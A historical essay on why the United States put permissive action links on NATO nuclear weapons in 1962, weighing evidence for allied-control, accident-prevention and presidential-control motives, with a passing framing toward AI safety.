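# Why the United States put code locks on its nuclear weapons: controlling allies or preventing accidents, and what the answer means for AI safety

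## How American warheads came to be carried by allied aircraft, and what the locks did

A permissive action link is a device in or on a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Many of the weapons were on bases that allied forces ran, and some were mounted under the wings of allied aircraft. Accounts differ on whether the locks were meant to keep the allies from firing the weapons, to prevent accidents, or to keep the decision to fire with the president. The disagreement matters to AI safety because the locks look like a precedent for offering safety measures to security agencies as tools of control.

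### Nuclear sharing

In the mid-1950s NATO planned to respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons from the start. Its members had failed to raise the conventional forces they had set as their goal, and late in 1954 Washington decided to make up the difference with nuclear weapons for NATO's forces, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an internal account by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). But American law did not let other countries have the weapons.

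Nuclear sharing was the way round this. Allied forces would train to deliver American warheads, which would stay in American hands until war came. In November 1957 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, decided that the United States would supply the warheads and their custodians, while the ally would build the storage sites, guard them from outside and house the Americans. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles took the plan to the NATO heads of government in Paris that December, and they agreed to stockpile warheads in Europe. In a war the president would release weapons to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general who also commanded US forces there, and American custodial units would then pass them to the allied crews.

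Some host governments asked for very little in return. West Germany and Italy raised no objection to the storage of weapons on their soil and did not ask when or how anyone might use them, as the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* reports from declassified records. (The Archive is a private research group in Washington that collects such records.)

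West Germany, Turkey, Italy, Greece, the Netherlands and Britain all acquired aircraft or missiles that could carry American warheads. British crews manned the Thor, an intermediate-range missile, and Italy and Turkey had a similar one, the Jupiter. Several allied armies had the Honest John, a short-range rocket, and heavy howitzers that could fire nuclear shells. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Victor Alert*, the main aircraft were fighter-bombers, at first the F-84 and then the F-104G Starfighter, which West Germany and others were acquiring in large numbers. In May 1965 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told his NATO colleagues that Western Europe held more than 5,900 American nuclear weapons, for US and allied forces together, and that about 1,800 more would follow within a year.

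### Quick reaction alert

NATO kept some aircraft and missiles armed and ready to launch within minutes, because a squadron might not have enough warning to fetch its bombs from storage. This was called quick reaction alert. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander extended it to the allied air forces he thought capable of it. Each squadron was to have two aircraft ready within fifteen minutes, and the procedures took effect that July.

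A State Department official who toured allied bases in April 1962 described one of these alert areas, on a West German airfield, in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). F-84s stood inside a fence with their bombs attached. German guards checked credentials at the gate and decided who went in, and the American visitors could enter only because German permission had arrived the day before. One American custodian stood by each plane with a pistol, which he could use to defend his own life or if the Germans asked him to. A German guard with a machine pistol stood almost beside him. One American officer was in the alert building, with a line to the command post. The American unit on the base had 56 men, none of whom counted as a guard.

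The Jupiter sites worked on the same principle. Each had three missiles standing upright behind a double fence with their warheads on, and crews manned the instruments around the clock so that they could launch within fifteen minutes. Launching took two keys, one held by an American officer and the other by an officer of the host country. Army weapons were slower and caused less worry. On the bases the official visited, the warheads for Honest John rockets and howitzers were kept in storage areas under American control, where American soldiers did act as guards.

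### What the law said about custody

Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred anyone, including foreign governments, from possessing an American atomic weapon. The Act regulates possession, control and transfer, but the word "custody" does not appear in it. Dulles seems to have introduced the word in Paris in 1957, and NATO's military headquarters then defined it. The United States had custody if anyone without authority would need "an act of force" to get at the weapons or secret information about them, but nobody specified how much force.

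Congress loosened the Act in 1958. Under section 91c the government could now transfer non-nuclear parts of weapons to allies, and under section 144 it could tell them more about weapon design. Section 123 required such agreements to be before Congress for sixty days, during which the two houses could veto them. The Act still banned foreign possession. Officials also assured the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw nuclear weapons, that the nuclear parts would remain separate from the aircraft or missile that was to carry them.

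This was easy to arrange with the older bombs, because their fissile material sat in a removable capsule that a custodian could lock away in another building. The United States began switching to sealed weapons, with the fissile material built in, in 1957, according to Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*. In April 1962 the German F-84s still had capsule bombs, but the squadron expected to change to F-104s with a sealed weapon about a year later. A custodian could still hold back a sealed weapon's arming plug, without which it would not detonate, and that was the rule for slower systems such as the Honest John. On alert aircraft there was no time to add the plug later, so the complete weapon had to be on the plane.

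By mid-1960 there were three opinions in Washington on whether this was legal. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, thought that the United States lost exclusive custody as soon as its bomb was attached to an allied aircraft, and that Congress would have to amend section 92 to permit it. Representative Chet Holifield, also of the committee, was more lenient about planes on the ground but objected to what happened "after the wheels are up." He thought the president had no power to let an allied plane take off with an American weapon before hostilities had started. The State and Defense Departments thought that both arrangements were lawful. The Pentagon conceded that the two governments jointly controlled the two-key missiles, but maintained that the American officer's power over the launch still amounted to full possession of the warhead.

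The Pentagon's position was hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of "possess". Even President Kennedy wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive.

### What the lock did

All of these arrangements depended on people: a custodian by the plane, an officer with a key, an ally that kept its agreements. A permissive action link built part of the control into the weapon itself.

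Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, explained the device in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, which Kennedy attached to his order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). For aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, proposed an electromechanical lock. The weapon would not work until the lock received a preset number. For bombs that could not easily take this lock, the commission proposed a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap. With either lock, an allied pilot who took off without authority could not arm his bomb.

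The lock restrains anyone who doesn't have the code, and Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it. If the American custodian on the airfield has the code, the lock is an obstacle to the allied crew and to intruders, but not to him. If a distant headquarters has it and sends it only with the order to fire, the lock also restrains the custodian and his commanding officer. Wiesner presented this flexibility as a convenience, since Washington could always release the code to the field and restore the earlier readiness. Because the same lock can restrain different people, a historian cannot tell from the hardware alone whom the government distrusted.

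### Accident and unauthorised use

A nuclear weapon can explode by accident, because of a fire, a crash, an electrical fault or a technician's mistake. Someone can also fire it on purpose without the president's authority, in which case the weapon is working as designed.

An incident in the Jupiter force illustrates the first kind of trouble. During an inspection, an explosive cord in one missile went off and moved the missile's top section, which held the warhead, slightly out of place. The men on the spot suspected that moisture had caused a short circuit. Nobody had tried to launch anything. Such accidents call for better wiring, explosives that tolerate a shock, and circuits that a stray current cannot complete, while stopping a pilot who decides to start the war himself takes a guard, a rule or a code. Elliott distinguishes safety features, which are meant to prevent accidents, from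 control features, which are meant to prevent deliberate misuse, though he adds that some devices do both.

Officials often used "safety" to mean preventing both accidents and unauthorized use. The Americans had painted a circle, called the no-lone zone, around each bomber on the German alert pad. Nobody was supposed to enter it without a companion who knew as much about the weapon as he did. The State Department official wrote that the rule guarded against both honest errors that might endanger safety and deliberate tampering. Its designers had meant two Americans to watch each other, but by 1962 the German guard was watching the American. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, had already named both problems in the title of an October 1958 report, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, which appears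 in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection.

The habit continued at least until 1996, when DoD's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control*, a chapter of a Pentagon manual, placed measures against deliberate launch without orders under the second of the department's "safety standards". The chapter ends on the principle that safety is inseparable from use control, the department's term for whatever allows authorised firing and prevents or delays the unauthorised kind. So when an official of the 1960s calls the locks a safety measure, we can't tell from the word which of the two problems he had in mind.

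"Unauthorised" is a loose word as well, because quite different people might do the firing. Wiesner's memorandum and a list that Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, drew up for a lecture have most of the same candidates:

- A deranged individual, American or allied, with access to a weapon. Wiesner's phrase was "an individual psychotic".
- An American commander who fires without the president's word, most plausibly in a crisis or when his own forces are under attack. In April 1961 Kennedy approved a NATO policy that grew out of a report with a recommendation on exactly this: local commanders should have orders not to use nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without explicit authority from the president or someone to whom he had passed it.
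- An allied force that takes the weapons assigned to it and uses them, on its own initiative or its government's.
- A thief, a terrorist group or an invading army that captures a weapon.

Most of the confusion between accidents and unauthorised use comes from the case of a deranged individual. He acts on purpose, so his act is unauthorised use, but it is senseless and serves no government's policy, so people tend to count it as an accident.

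### Chronology, 1957 to 1964

Most of these dates come from the history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The numbered National Security Action Memoranda (NSAMs) were presidential orders.

- December 1957: NATO's heads of government agree in Paris to set up stocks of American warheads in Europe.
- February 1958: Britain and the United States conclude the agreement on Thor missiles. The warheads reach England in October.
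- 1958: Congress amends the Atomic Energy Act to allow closer nuclear cooperation with allies.
- October 1958: Iklé completes his report at RAND.
- January 1960: The supreme commander orders allied strike aircraft onto quick reaction alert, with effect from July.
- Late 1960: Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy tour NATO's nuclear bases.
- April 1961: Kennedy approves a new NATO policy with more emphasis on conventional forces.
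- 20 May 1961: Kennedy halts the dispersal of further warheads (their transfer to forward bases) for allied forces.
- 10 April 1962: In NSAM 143 Kennedy permits limited dispersal for allied forces and tells the Atomic Energy Commission to develop permissive action links as early as practicable.
- 6 June 1962: In NSAM 160 Kennedy orders the locks.
- 23 October 1962: In NSAM 197 he requires the Pentagon to get his approval in principle before it begins any new programme of nuclear cooperation with an ally.
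- 25 October 1962: In NSAM 199 he permits the loading of certain weapons onto NATO alert aircraft.
- 22 March 1963: The lock programme receives the highest national priority, in the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).
- 13 November 1963: Kennedy (1963) approves procedures for writing nuclear safety rules and, in the same memorandum, asks for a summary of the procedures for permissive links.
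- June 1964: In NSAM 305 President Lyndon Johnson authorises that year's dispersals, subject to the lock policy of NSAM 160.

There are three competing readings of why the United States introduced the locks. The allied-control reading, which Elliott and Bellovin both adopt, is that it mainly wanted to keep allied forces from using American warheads. The safety reading is that it mainly wanted to prevent accidents and firing by a deranged individual. The presidential-control reading is that it mainly wanted to keep the decision to fire with the president, rather than with American or allied forces.

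## The case that the locks were meant to keep allies from firing American warheads

Bellovin puts the allied-control reading most bluntly. In his list of the people the locks are supposed to stop, he marks "our allies" as "the original motivation". He supports this only briefly, with a few slides on the outlook of the time: the Soviets feared the Germans, the Greeks and Turks hated each other, and Congress was pressing for firmer American control over the weapons in Europe. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) examines how the government came to develop the locks. The book's published description mentions four dangers (accidents, terrorists, allies, and battlefield commanders acting on their own) but doesn't rank allies first.

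The better evidence for the reading lies in what officials saw, wrote and ordered between 1960 and 1962.

### The tour of NATO's bases

In November and December 1960, Representative Chet Holifield and four other members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO's nuclear bases. They visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. John Graham of the Atomic Energy Commission and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory, went with them.

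*Harold M. Agnew* (Garwin, 2015), a memoir by a fellow physicist who had known him since graduate school, says that the alert aircraft in West Germany appalled Agnew. A German pilot might have decided on his own to drop his American bomb on the Soviet Union or elsewhere in Europe. To prevent this, the United States had posted one soldier with an automatic rifle at the end of the runway, who was to shoot if any aircraft tried to take off with an American warhead.

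Agnew told a longer version for the rest of his life. Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* describes a conference where he told it as the keynote speaker. In the written account quoted there, the sentry is an eighteen-year-old with a carbine, standing on the tarmac. The inspectors ask him what he would do if the pilot suddenly started to take off, on a whim or because German commanders had bypassed the Americans. He says he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb.

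This is safer than it sounds. A fission bomb needs the conventional explosive around its core to go off evenly, and a bullet would probably wreck the mechanism or set the explosive off at a single point. In 1960 and 1961, Agnew was responsible for tests at Los Alamos to make sure that existing weapons would produce no significant nuclear yield if the explosive went off at a single point.

It is unclear how much of the story is true. The quoted account describes its details as "hazy" and leaves open whether the plane and pilot were German or Turkish. Garwin, writing more than fifty years after the event, places them in Germany, gives the soldier a different gun and position, and leaves out Agnew's advice. The State Department official who inspected a German alert area in April 1962 found a lone American with a pistol beside each plane. Practice may have differed between bases or changed after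 the tour. The story may also have been embellished in retelling. But all three accounts agree on the main point, that very few Americans stood between an allied pilot and a usable bomb.

Garwin is a better witness to what came next, because he took part in it. After the trip Agnew went to Donald Cotter, who managed the programme for the Mk-7 bomb at the Sandia laboratory, and the two set out to add a coded device to that bomb and to every other nuclear weapon on foreign soil. Holifield arranged for Agnew to meet Wiesner, who then hurried the idea through the White House with Garwin and his assistant Spurgeon Keeny. If Garwin's account is right, the sight of American bombs on allied planes led fairly directly to Kennedy's order. But Agnew was also worried by a wrongly refitted arming wire he had seen on the same tour, which would have been dangerous whoever flew the plane.

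### The committee's report

Papers from early 1961 largely answer the objection that this reading depends on what participants remembered in old age. On 15 February, about two months after the tour, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent Kennedy a summary of its findings with a covering letter from Holifield. Graham had reviewed the report, and consultants from Los Alamos and Livermore, the country's two centres of warhead design, had checked it word by word. Holifield drew the president's attention to the Jupiter bases in Italy and Turkey, and to the risk of unauthorised use and accidental detonation under what he called the "fictional" system of custody.

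By "fictional" he meant that the Americans possessed the weapons mainly on paper. In its report, which the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) quotes at length, the committee found "serious doubt" whether the custodians' limited hold on the alert weapons satisfied section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act, which bans foreign possession. It accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Act. Nobody had told the committee about the alert order of January 1960 at the time. The committee wrote that if the government wanted to keep sharing possession in practice, it should ask Congress to change the law. It also recommended a permissive action link on all weapons in NATO Europe.

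The legal doubt helps explain why a lock would have appealed to people worried about allies in particular. A code can be sent by radio, so a coded lock could do for alert aircraft what the arming plug did for slower weapons. An ally's plane could carry the bomb, but the bomb would be useless without the code, which the United States would still hold. A bomb on an American plane raised no question under section 92, so this argument for locks applied only to allied forces.

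Members of the committee also feared that someone might seize the weapons. The National Security Archive (2019) has published a record of what they and their staff told the State Department at the end of 1960. The staff saw "a real threat in Turkey", where the army had overthrown the government that May. They thought that coup leaders in an unstable country might take poorly protected weapons and use them to threaten rival forces or the government, or that host-country troops might take weapons from the American custodians and use them. A Turkish general had alarmed them at a cocktail party by complaining that NATO was a defensive alliance and saying it should launch a pre-emptive war at once. In January 1961 Holifield asked the outgoing Eisenhower administration not to send Congress an agreement on nuclear cooperation with Italy, partly because of the risk of a coup, but Eisenhower sent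 it.

The committee was not always careful in its claims. Its staff said that Turkey had been so unstable during the coup that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had twice almost ordered all the weapons removed. Norstad denied this after seeing the record. He said that officers had reviewed the evacuation plans to make sure they were up to date, as they did routinely, and that he had not known about the review. The papers therefore show that influential members of Congress feared a seizure, but they don't establish how close one ever came to happening.

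The report does not fit the allied-control reading perfectly either. Many of its recommendations, such as better communications and more bomb-disposal staff, had nothing to do with distrust of allies. It asked for locks on every weapon in NATO Europe, including those of American units. It also listed six ways the alliance might hold its weapons in future, ranging from complete American possession to handing them over to individual NATO countries. A committee that wanted above all to keep nuclear weapons from allies would hardly have listed the last option. Its members seem to have objected to the pretence, and to learning about it late, as much as to the allies themselves.

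### The halt to weapons for allied forces

The government's actions in 1961 are stronger evidence than anyone's statements. Shortly before leaving office, Eisenhower had approved a plan to send more warheads to forward bases, for both American and allied forces. On 7 February 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission wrote to Kennedy that it would hold back the weapons until he had a chance to review the plan. The letter was written by Graham, the acting chairman, who had been on the tour a few weeks earlier. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the commission doubted the wisdom of sending more nuclear weapons abroad, especially to Western Europe, and feared that civilians were losing control of the weapons to the military.

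The Joint Chiefs of Staff protested. On 11 April Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, proposed a compromise. He wrote that American forces should get their weapons as fast as the factories could supply them, but that no more should go out for allied forces until the administration had finished studying nuclear support for NATO. Kennedy accepted this on 20 May. For almost eleven months his government sent new warheads to American units while withholding them from allied ones.

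This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of the locks offers. Kennedy stopped only the allied weapons, although a fear of accidents or of disobedient American commanders would have applied to both kinds of unit.

His stated reason, more neutral than distrust, was that he wanted the studies of NATO strategy finished first. He was also already thinking of relying more on conventional forces, which would have reduced the need for nuclear weapons in allied hands. The National Security Archive attributes the halt to worry about the security of the weapons, and says that Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, kept it in force until plans for the locks were under way. The order of events supports the Archive's account. In a memorandum dated 16 March 1962, which led Kennedy to lift the halt, Gilpatric reported that the Pentagon had corrected weaknesses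 in security and custody and was developing a permissive action link, as an urgent priority, for the weapons assigned to allied forces. He warned that withholding warheads that Washington had promised would badly disrupt the alliance.

Kennedy agreed, and his order of 10 April 1962 gave the same reason. It directed the Atomic Energy Commission to produce the links "to increase custodial control" of weapons dispersed for non-American NATO forces. This was two months before the order for locks on everything in NATO. But the April order also called for a maximum effort to install links in nuclear weapons deployed abroad, with no mention of whose forces would use the weapons, so the aim was already starting to widen.

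Allied forces also received less powerful bombs. Gilpatric's plan held back four high-yield weapons meant for allied strike aircraft, along with the information needed to use them. The Atomic Energy Commission had its own reason for this, a fear that design secrets would leak. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962)* records that on 1 May Gilpatric, Bundy and others met Holifield and the senior members of his committee to explain why the shipments were starting again. Committee members approved of Kennedy's decision to keep two-stage weapons, or hydrogen bombs, off allied fighter-bombers, according to a National Security Archive text that OpEdNews reprinted. They still wondered whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs already on those planes.

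### What the laboratories were guarding against

The memorandum *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) describes the devices, which the laboratories were still working on. Its author had visited the Atomic Energy Commission's installations the week before. The signature is barely legible but seems to be that of General Maxwell D. Taylor, who was then Kennedy's military adviser and became chairman of the Joint Chiefs that October.

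Taylor, if it was him, found two projects. One was a simple combination lock at Sandia, "directed primarily" at protecting the Jupiter missiles in Europe from unauthorised use. It would be ready for the Jupiters in the autumn and would also fit some other existing weapons. The lock was meant to stop deliberate misuse and offered no protection against sabotage or tampering. An intruder who knew how to take the warhead apart could get past it in two to four hours.

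Livermore was working on a more ambitious device, which would protect against both misuse and tampering. Livermore's scientists had considered several cases, which the memorandum lists in this order: an ally seizing a weapon, a psychotic trying to fire one, a saboteur trying to fire or disable one, and the theft of a complete weapon. To cover them all, the device had to be complex, and it would need a special communications network to get the code to the weapon in time. It would take several years to perfect, and engineers could build it into new weapons but could not add it to old ones.

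The order of a list is weak evidence, and Sandia's choice of the Jupiter is stronger. A deranged individual would have had trouble firing one, since a launch needed two keys and a whole crew. If the main fear had been a lone madman, a bomb under the wing of a fighter would have been a more natural place to start. But a government or an army that took over the whole site could overpower the man with the American key.

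The two-to-four-hour delay is mixed evidence that the locks were aimed at allies. A madman is unlikely to have that long alone with a warhead, while soldiers who control the base might, which suggests that somebody had thought about an organised seizure. But a lock that holds for four hours would only delay a determined ally, at best giving the Americans time to notice and respond.

The memorandum also shows that the engineering is limited evidence of what the president wanted. The scientists were working on their own initiative and had set their own objectives. Policy-makers had not told them how well the device had to perform, which weapons it was for, or where in the chain of command the code would be. The scientists, or at least their visitor, had put an ally first without any such guidance. Wiesner's paper of 29 May came closer to providing it. The narrowest programme he offered Kennedy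 covered only the Jupiters and the alert aircraft of allied forces.

### The Jupiters and the order of October 1962

State Department officials had been uneasy about the Jupiters for years. Henry Owen of the department's policy planning staff wrote early in 1959 that the missiles would give Turkey a lasting power to start a general war by firing them "in haste or error". He thought an irresponsible government might come to power there, and that the United States would find it hard to take the missiles back. He had the same doubts about West Germany, then a possible site. The National Security Archive also reports that in 1961 Chester Bowles, the under secretary of state, asked Robert McNamara to make sure the Turks could not use the missiles effectively without American cooperation. Kennedy had by then decided to go ahead in Turkey despite the committee's objections. McNamara answered that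 the Pentagon was putting in place "the best feasible methods of control" and had set up a group to improve them.

Bowles's request is probably the plainest statement by a senior official that the aim was to control allies. He named the ally and the weapon, and he wanted the safeguard to stay in place as long as the missiles did.

The Cuban missile crisis strained these arrangements. On 20 October 1962 Kennedy told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, to have the Joint Chiefs order the Americans at the Jupiter bases in Turkey not to fire without his personal authorisation, even if the Soviets attacked them in reply to American action against Cuba. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* reports their conversation on 22 October. Nitze said that the Chiefs considered their existing instructions sufficient and objected to repeating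 them. He mentioned that NATO's plans called for nuclear war if the Soviets struck. Kennedy insisted, saying he wanted to be sure that "these fellows" at the sites did not fire because they thought the United States was under attack.

Within an hour Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent an urgent message to the NATO commander. Nobody was to fire the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy without specific authorisation from the president. If anyone tried, the American custodians were "to destroy or make inoperable the weapons".

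People who hold the allied-control reading often use the order as evidence, but Kennedy's words in the meeting don't fit that reading well. He was worried that people at the sites might misread a local attack, and his instructions went to Americans. He distrusted the Chiefs' assurances more openly than he did any ally. This evidence suggests he wanted control over everyone who could fire the weapons.

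Taylor's last instruction is different. A custodian who obeyed orders could prevent a normal launch by refusing to turn his key. He would need to wreck the missile only if someone might take the key or find a way around it, and the Italian and Turkish crews beside him were best placed to do that. This is an inference, since the message does not name them, but it is hard to see who else a custodian was likely to meet on a Jupiter site in the middle of a crisis. Taylor was asking the custodian to do by hand the job of a lock that Sandia had expected to have ready for these missiles that same autumn.

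### Greece, Turkey and the Cyprus war

Twelve years later Greece and Turkey, two allies with American warheads on their soil, came close to fighting each other. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank* recounts that on 15 July 1974 the military government in Athens used Greek officers in Cyprus's National Guard to overthrow the island's president. Turkey invaded on 20 July. The Greek government collapsed, and Greece withdrew its forces from NATO's military structure.

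Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, told the British foreign secretary by telephone that the nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured". The National Security Archive found this in a British government file on the crisis. Kissinger did not explain what he meant. He could have meant extra guards, bombs taken off alert aircraft, or weapons moved elsewhere.

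In Bellovin's more dramatic version, the army and air force of one of the two countries, which he doesn't name, apparently confronted each other over American nuclear weapons. He also reports that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974. The released copy of the Pentagon's history neither confirms nor refutes his account. It records that the United States removed all the weapons without locks from one location in December 1974, but censors deleted the name, and the place may have had nothing to do with Cyprus. The stand-off is best treated as a rumour until a document confirms it.

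The record for 1975 is firmer. Congress cut off military aid to Turkey that February because the Turks had used American weapons in the invasion, and Turkey responded by closing American bases. On 9 August President Gerald Ford discussed the warheads in Turkey with James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Brown thought the Turks had behaved responsibly on the whole, although "a couple of Turks" had wandered into what were probably the storage areas. Schlesinger wanted to avoid a "nasty incident". He suggested that if the weapons had to be removed, the Americans could tell the Turkish government there had been some mistake and then get the weapons out.

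This evidence shows that the danger the Joint Committee had described after its tour, an ally's forces taking American warheads from their custodians, still seemed real enough for a president to discuss. It can't prove what Kennedy had in mind in 1962. The fear outlasted the crisis over the bases. In September 1975 a Pentagon official listed reasons for reducing the number of weapons in Europe, including that many in Congress thought certain storage sites vulnerable to "takeover in a coup".

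## The case that the locks were meant to prevent accidents and the act of a madman

The idea of locking the warhead is older than the fear of allied alert aircraft. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves in October 1958, more than two years before the Joint Committee reported on its tour. Iklé and his co-authors at RAND, G. J. Aronson and A. Madansky, also wanted more environmental sensors, which are switches that hold a weapon's circuits open until they detect the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a launch.

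Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), a blog post, quotes Iklé's account of his worry that deterrence "cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman". Until 1957 American weapons had no safety locks, and sometimes a single airman had access to a weapon and could have set it off. Iklé recommended that two people always be in charge of the critical controls, and that the government install coded locks. He doesn't mention allied forces in this passage, and NATO didn't put allied aircraft on quick reaction alert until fifteen months after he finished the report.

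Iklé also remembered that RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon, and that General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force then had every one of his recommendations carried out. That can't be right about the locks, since Kennedy did not order them for NATO's weapons until June 1962. But Iklé's work did help bring about the military's formal screening of people whose jobs gave them access to nuclear weapons, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for most of his career, also thinks that Iklé's lock, sealed inside the warhead, was perhaps the first conception of the permissive action link.

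### What the laboratories were already building

Iklé's report reached engineers who were already working on the problem. The new sealed weapons always contained everything they needed to explode, which worried some of the people responsible for them. In February 1957 Donald Quarles, a former president of Sandia who had become secretary of the Air Force, had a board of officers examine the designs. The board made eighteen recommendations within seven weeks. Stevens writes that some people at Sandia complained of nit-picking, but the laboratory spent a year on remedies.

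Sandia's engineers also tried to work out how much risk was tolerable. According to Martin Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, in one attempt they assumed that a risk was acceptable if accidental detonations would kill about as many Americans in an average year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did.

In July 1957 Quarles, by then deputy secretary of defence, asked the Atomic Energy Commission how it could make the weapons safer. Sandia replied in February 1959 with a report whose contents it had agreed with Los Alamos and Livermore. Its main author, Carl Carlson, reviewed the accidents to date and concluded that the real opportunities to improve safety were in the electrical systems of the weapons and the aircraft. The report suggested sensing switches and a locked cap over the socket through which a warhead received its signals. Carlson was in touch with Iklé,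 who visited Sandia and looked at the hardware.

Stevens worked on the first of these switches. In January 1958 he briefed an Air Force safety group on a warhead for several long-range missiles, including the Jupiter. The group concluded that anyone who knew the circuits could deliberately detonate the warhead with a little equipment and time, so the guards were the main protection. Stevens's supervisor, Robert Peurifoy, refused to rely on the guards and had Stevens add a pair of switches that would close only under the forces of flight. They were originally meant to respond to the deceleration of re-entry, but the Army's engineers objected that this might interfere with their own arming equipment. Sandia reversed the switches so that they responded to the launch instead.

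By May 1959 Sandia had a programme to put such devices into every warhead bound for Europe, for both American and allied units. The laboratories wanted to protect the weapons from their handlers' mistakes. Sandia's engineers called the devices "goofproofers", and the Air Force replied that it had no personnel who goofed off. The laboratories were altering the weapons before anyone from Congress had gone to look at them.

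### How a safety switch became a lock

The lock itself came out of this programme. A sensing switch is no use in an atomic demolition charge, because soldiers put the charge in place by hand and there is no flight to distinguish real use from storage. Donald Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, invented a switch that relied on electrical pulses instead. It sat inside the weapon's case and closed when it received a particular series of pulses from outside. Stevens calls the series a code "but not in a cryptographic sense", which presumably means that it had to be unlike any stray current but didn't have to be secret.

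In 1960 Leon Smith and Donald Cotter of Sandia described the switch to Harold Agnew during a routine briefing on new parts for electrical safety. Agnew then joined the committee's tour. Stevens writes that when Agnew returned, he saw that the switch could address the committee's worry about custody.

If Stevens is right, the lock began as a safety component and its inventor wasn't thinking about allies. This is the best evidence for the safety reading, but it concerns only where the hardware came from. The switch was one of many new components until Agnew returned from a tour of the allied bases with a different use for it. Stevens had no part in this episode and relied on documents and conversations with people who did. Garwin instead says that Agnew and Cotter set out to develop a coded device only after the tour.

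The two accounts can both be true if Agnew and Cotter were adapting a switch that Cotter's colleagues already had. Agnew does not seem to have got the idea directly from RAND, since Garwin reports that Agnew first learned of Iklé's paper in 2012. Livermore's more elaborate lock, which was also supposed to resist tampering, is more clearly connected to Iklé. Stevens dates Livermore's research to 1958 or earlier and says it was partly connected with Iklé's work.

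### The wire on the Mark 7

Agnew had his own safety reason. On the tour he saw a wire in the wrong position on a Mark 7, a fission bomb that fighters carried under the wing.

The bomb had a small propeller that formed part of its arming mechanism. While the bomb hung from the aircraft, a wire kept the propeller's shaft from turning. When the pilot released the bomb, a lanyard pulled the wire out, and air could spin the propeller as the bomb fell. The arrangement was meant to ensure that this part of the arming happened only after release.

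On the bomb Agnew saw, someone had pulled the wire out and pushed it only partway back, so it no longer held the shaft. If the aircraft had taken off, even for practice, the wind under the wing would have turned the propeller with the bomb still attached. A hard landing might then have knocked the bomb loose, and Garwin says a nuclear explosion would have been much more likely than with the wire in place.

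Nobody in this chain of events has to want an explosion. A mechanic's mistake and a bad landing are enough. Yet the wire pointed Agnew towards the same device as the German alert aircraft did. The propeller responded to wind, and wind can't tell an attack from a training flight. A switch that waits for a coded signal adds a condition that neither the weather nor a careless mechanic is likely to meet. This was Wilkes's reasoning about the demolition charge, applied to a bomb. (How many real accidents such a switch would have stopped is a separate question.)

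Garwin lists the wire among the "other problems" on the tour, after the danger of a rogue German pilot. He also writes that Agnew and Cotter wanted to add a "use-control device" to the bomb's existing safety features, which suggests that they already saw the lock as different from an ordinary safety part. The wire was a real reason for the lock, but probably a secondary one.

### Goldsboro and the briefing of February 1961

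The new administration was also thinking about accidents. On 24 January 1961, four days after Kennedy's inauguration, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton bombs fell out. One came down by parachute and went through its normal arming sequence, except that one switch was still set to "safe". The National Security Archive (2022), which published Sandia's reports on the crash, says that this switch prevented a detonation. Stevens adds that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs behave better in such a crash. The kits were available, but the Air Force had not yet installed them.

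Four weeks later Marvin Stern, who oversaw research on strategic weapons at the Pentagon, briefed Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state who was reviewing NATO policy for Kennedy. Jerome Wiesner also attended. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records that Stern had spent six months studying the weapons in the United States and had found "a serious danger of nuclear accident".

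Stern started with the Goldsboro accident. He had himself found a weapon in a storage depot with at least one safety device in the armed position. A Nike-Hercules air-defence missile and a Matador cruise missile had both launched by mistake, and all of the Matador's safety devices had moved to the armed position. By luck, neither missile carried a nuclear warhead. At a depot in Seneca, New York, a serviceman had screwed together two parts of a warhead and closed all of its circuits. Stern said the warhead would have exploded at once if it had contained one more component, whose name censors have deleted from the record. He blamed some of the danger on "idiots and super patriots", and thought things were at least as bad in the NATO area.

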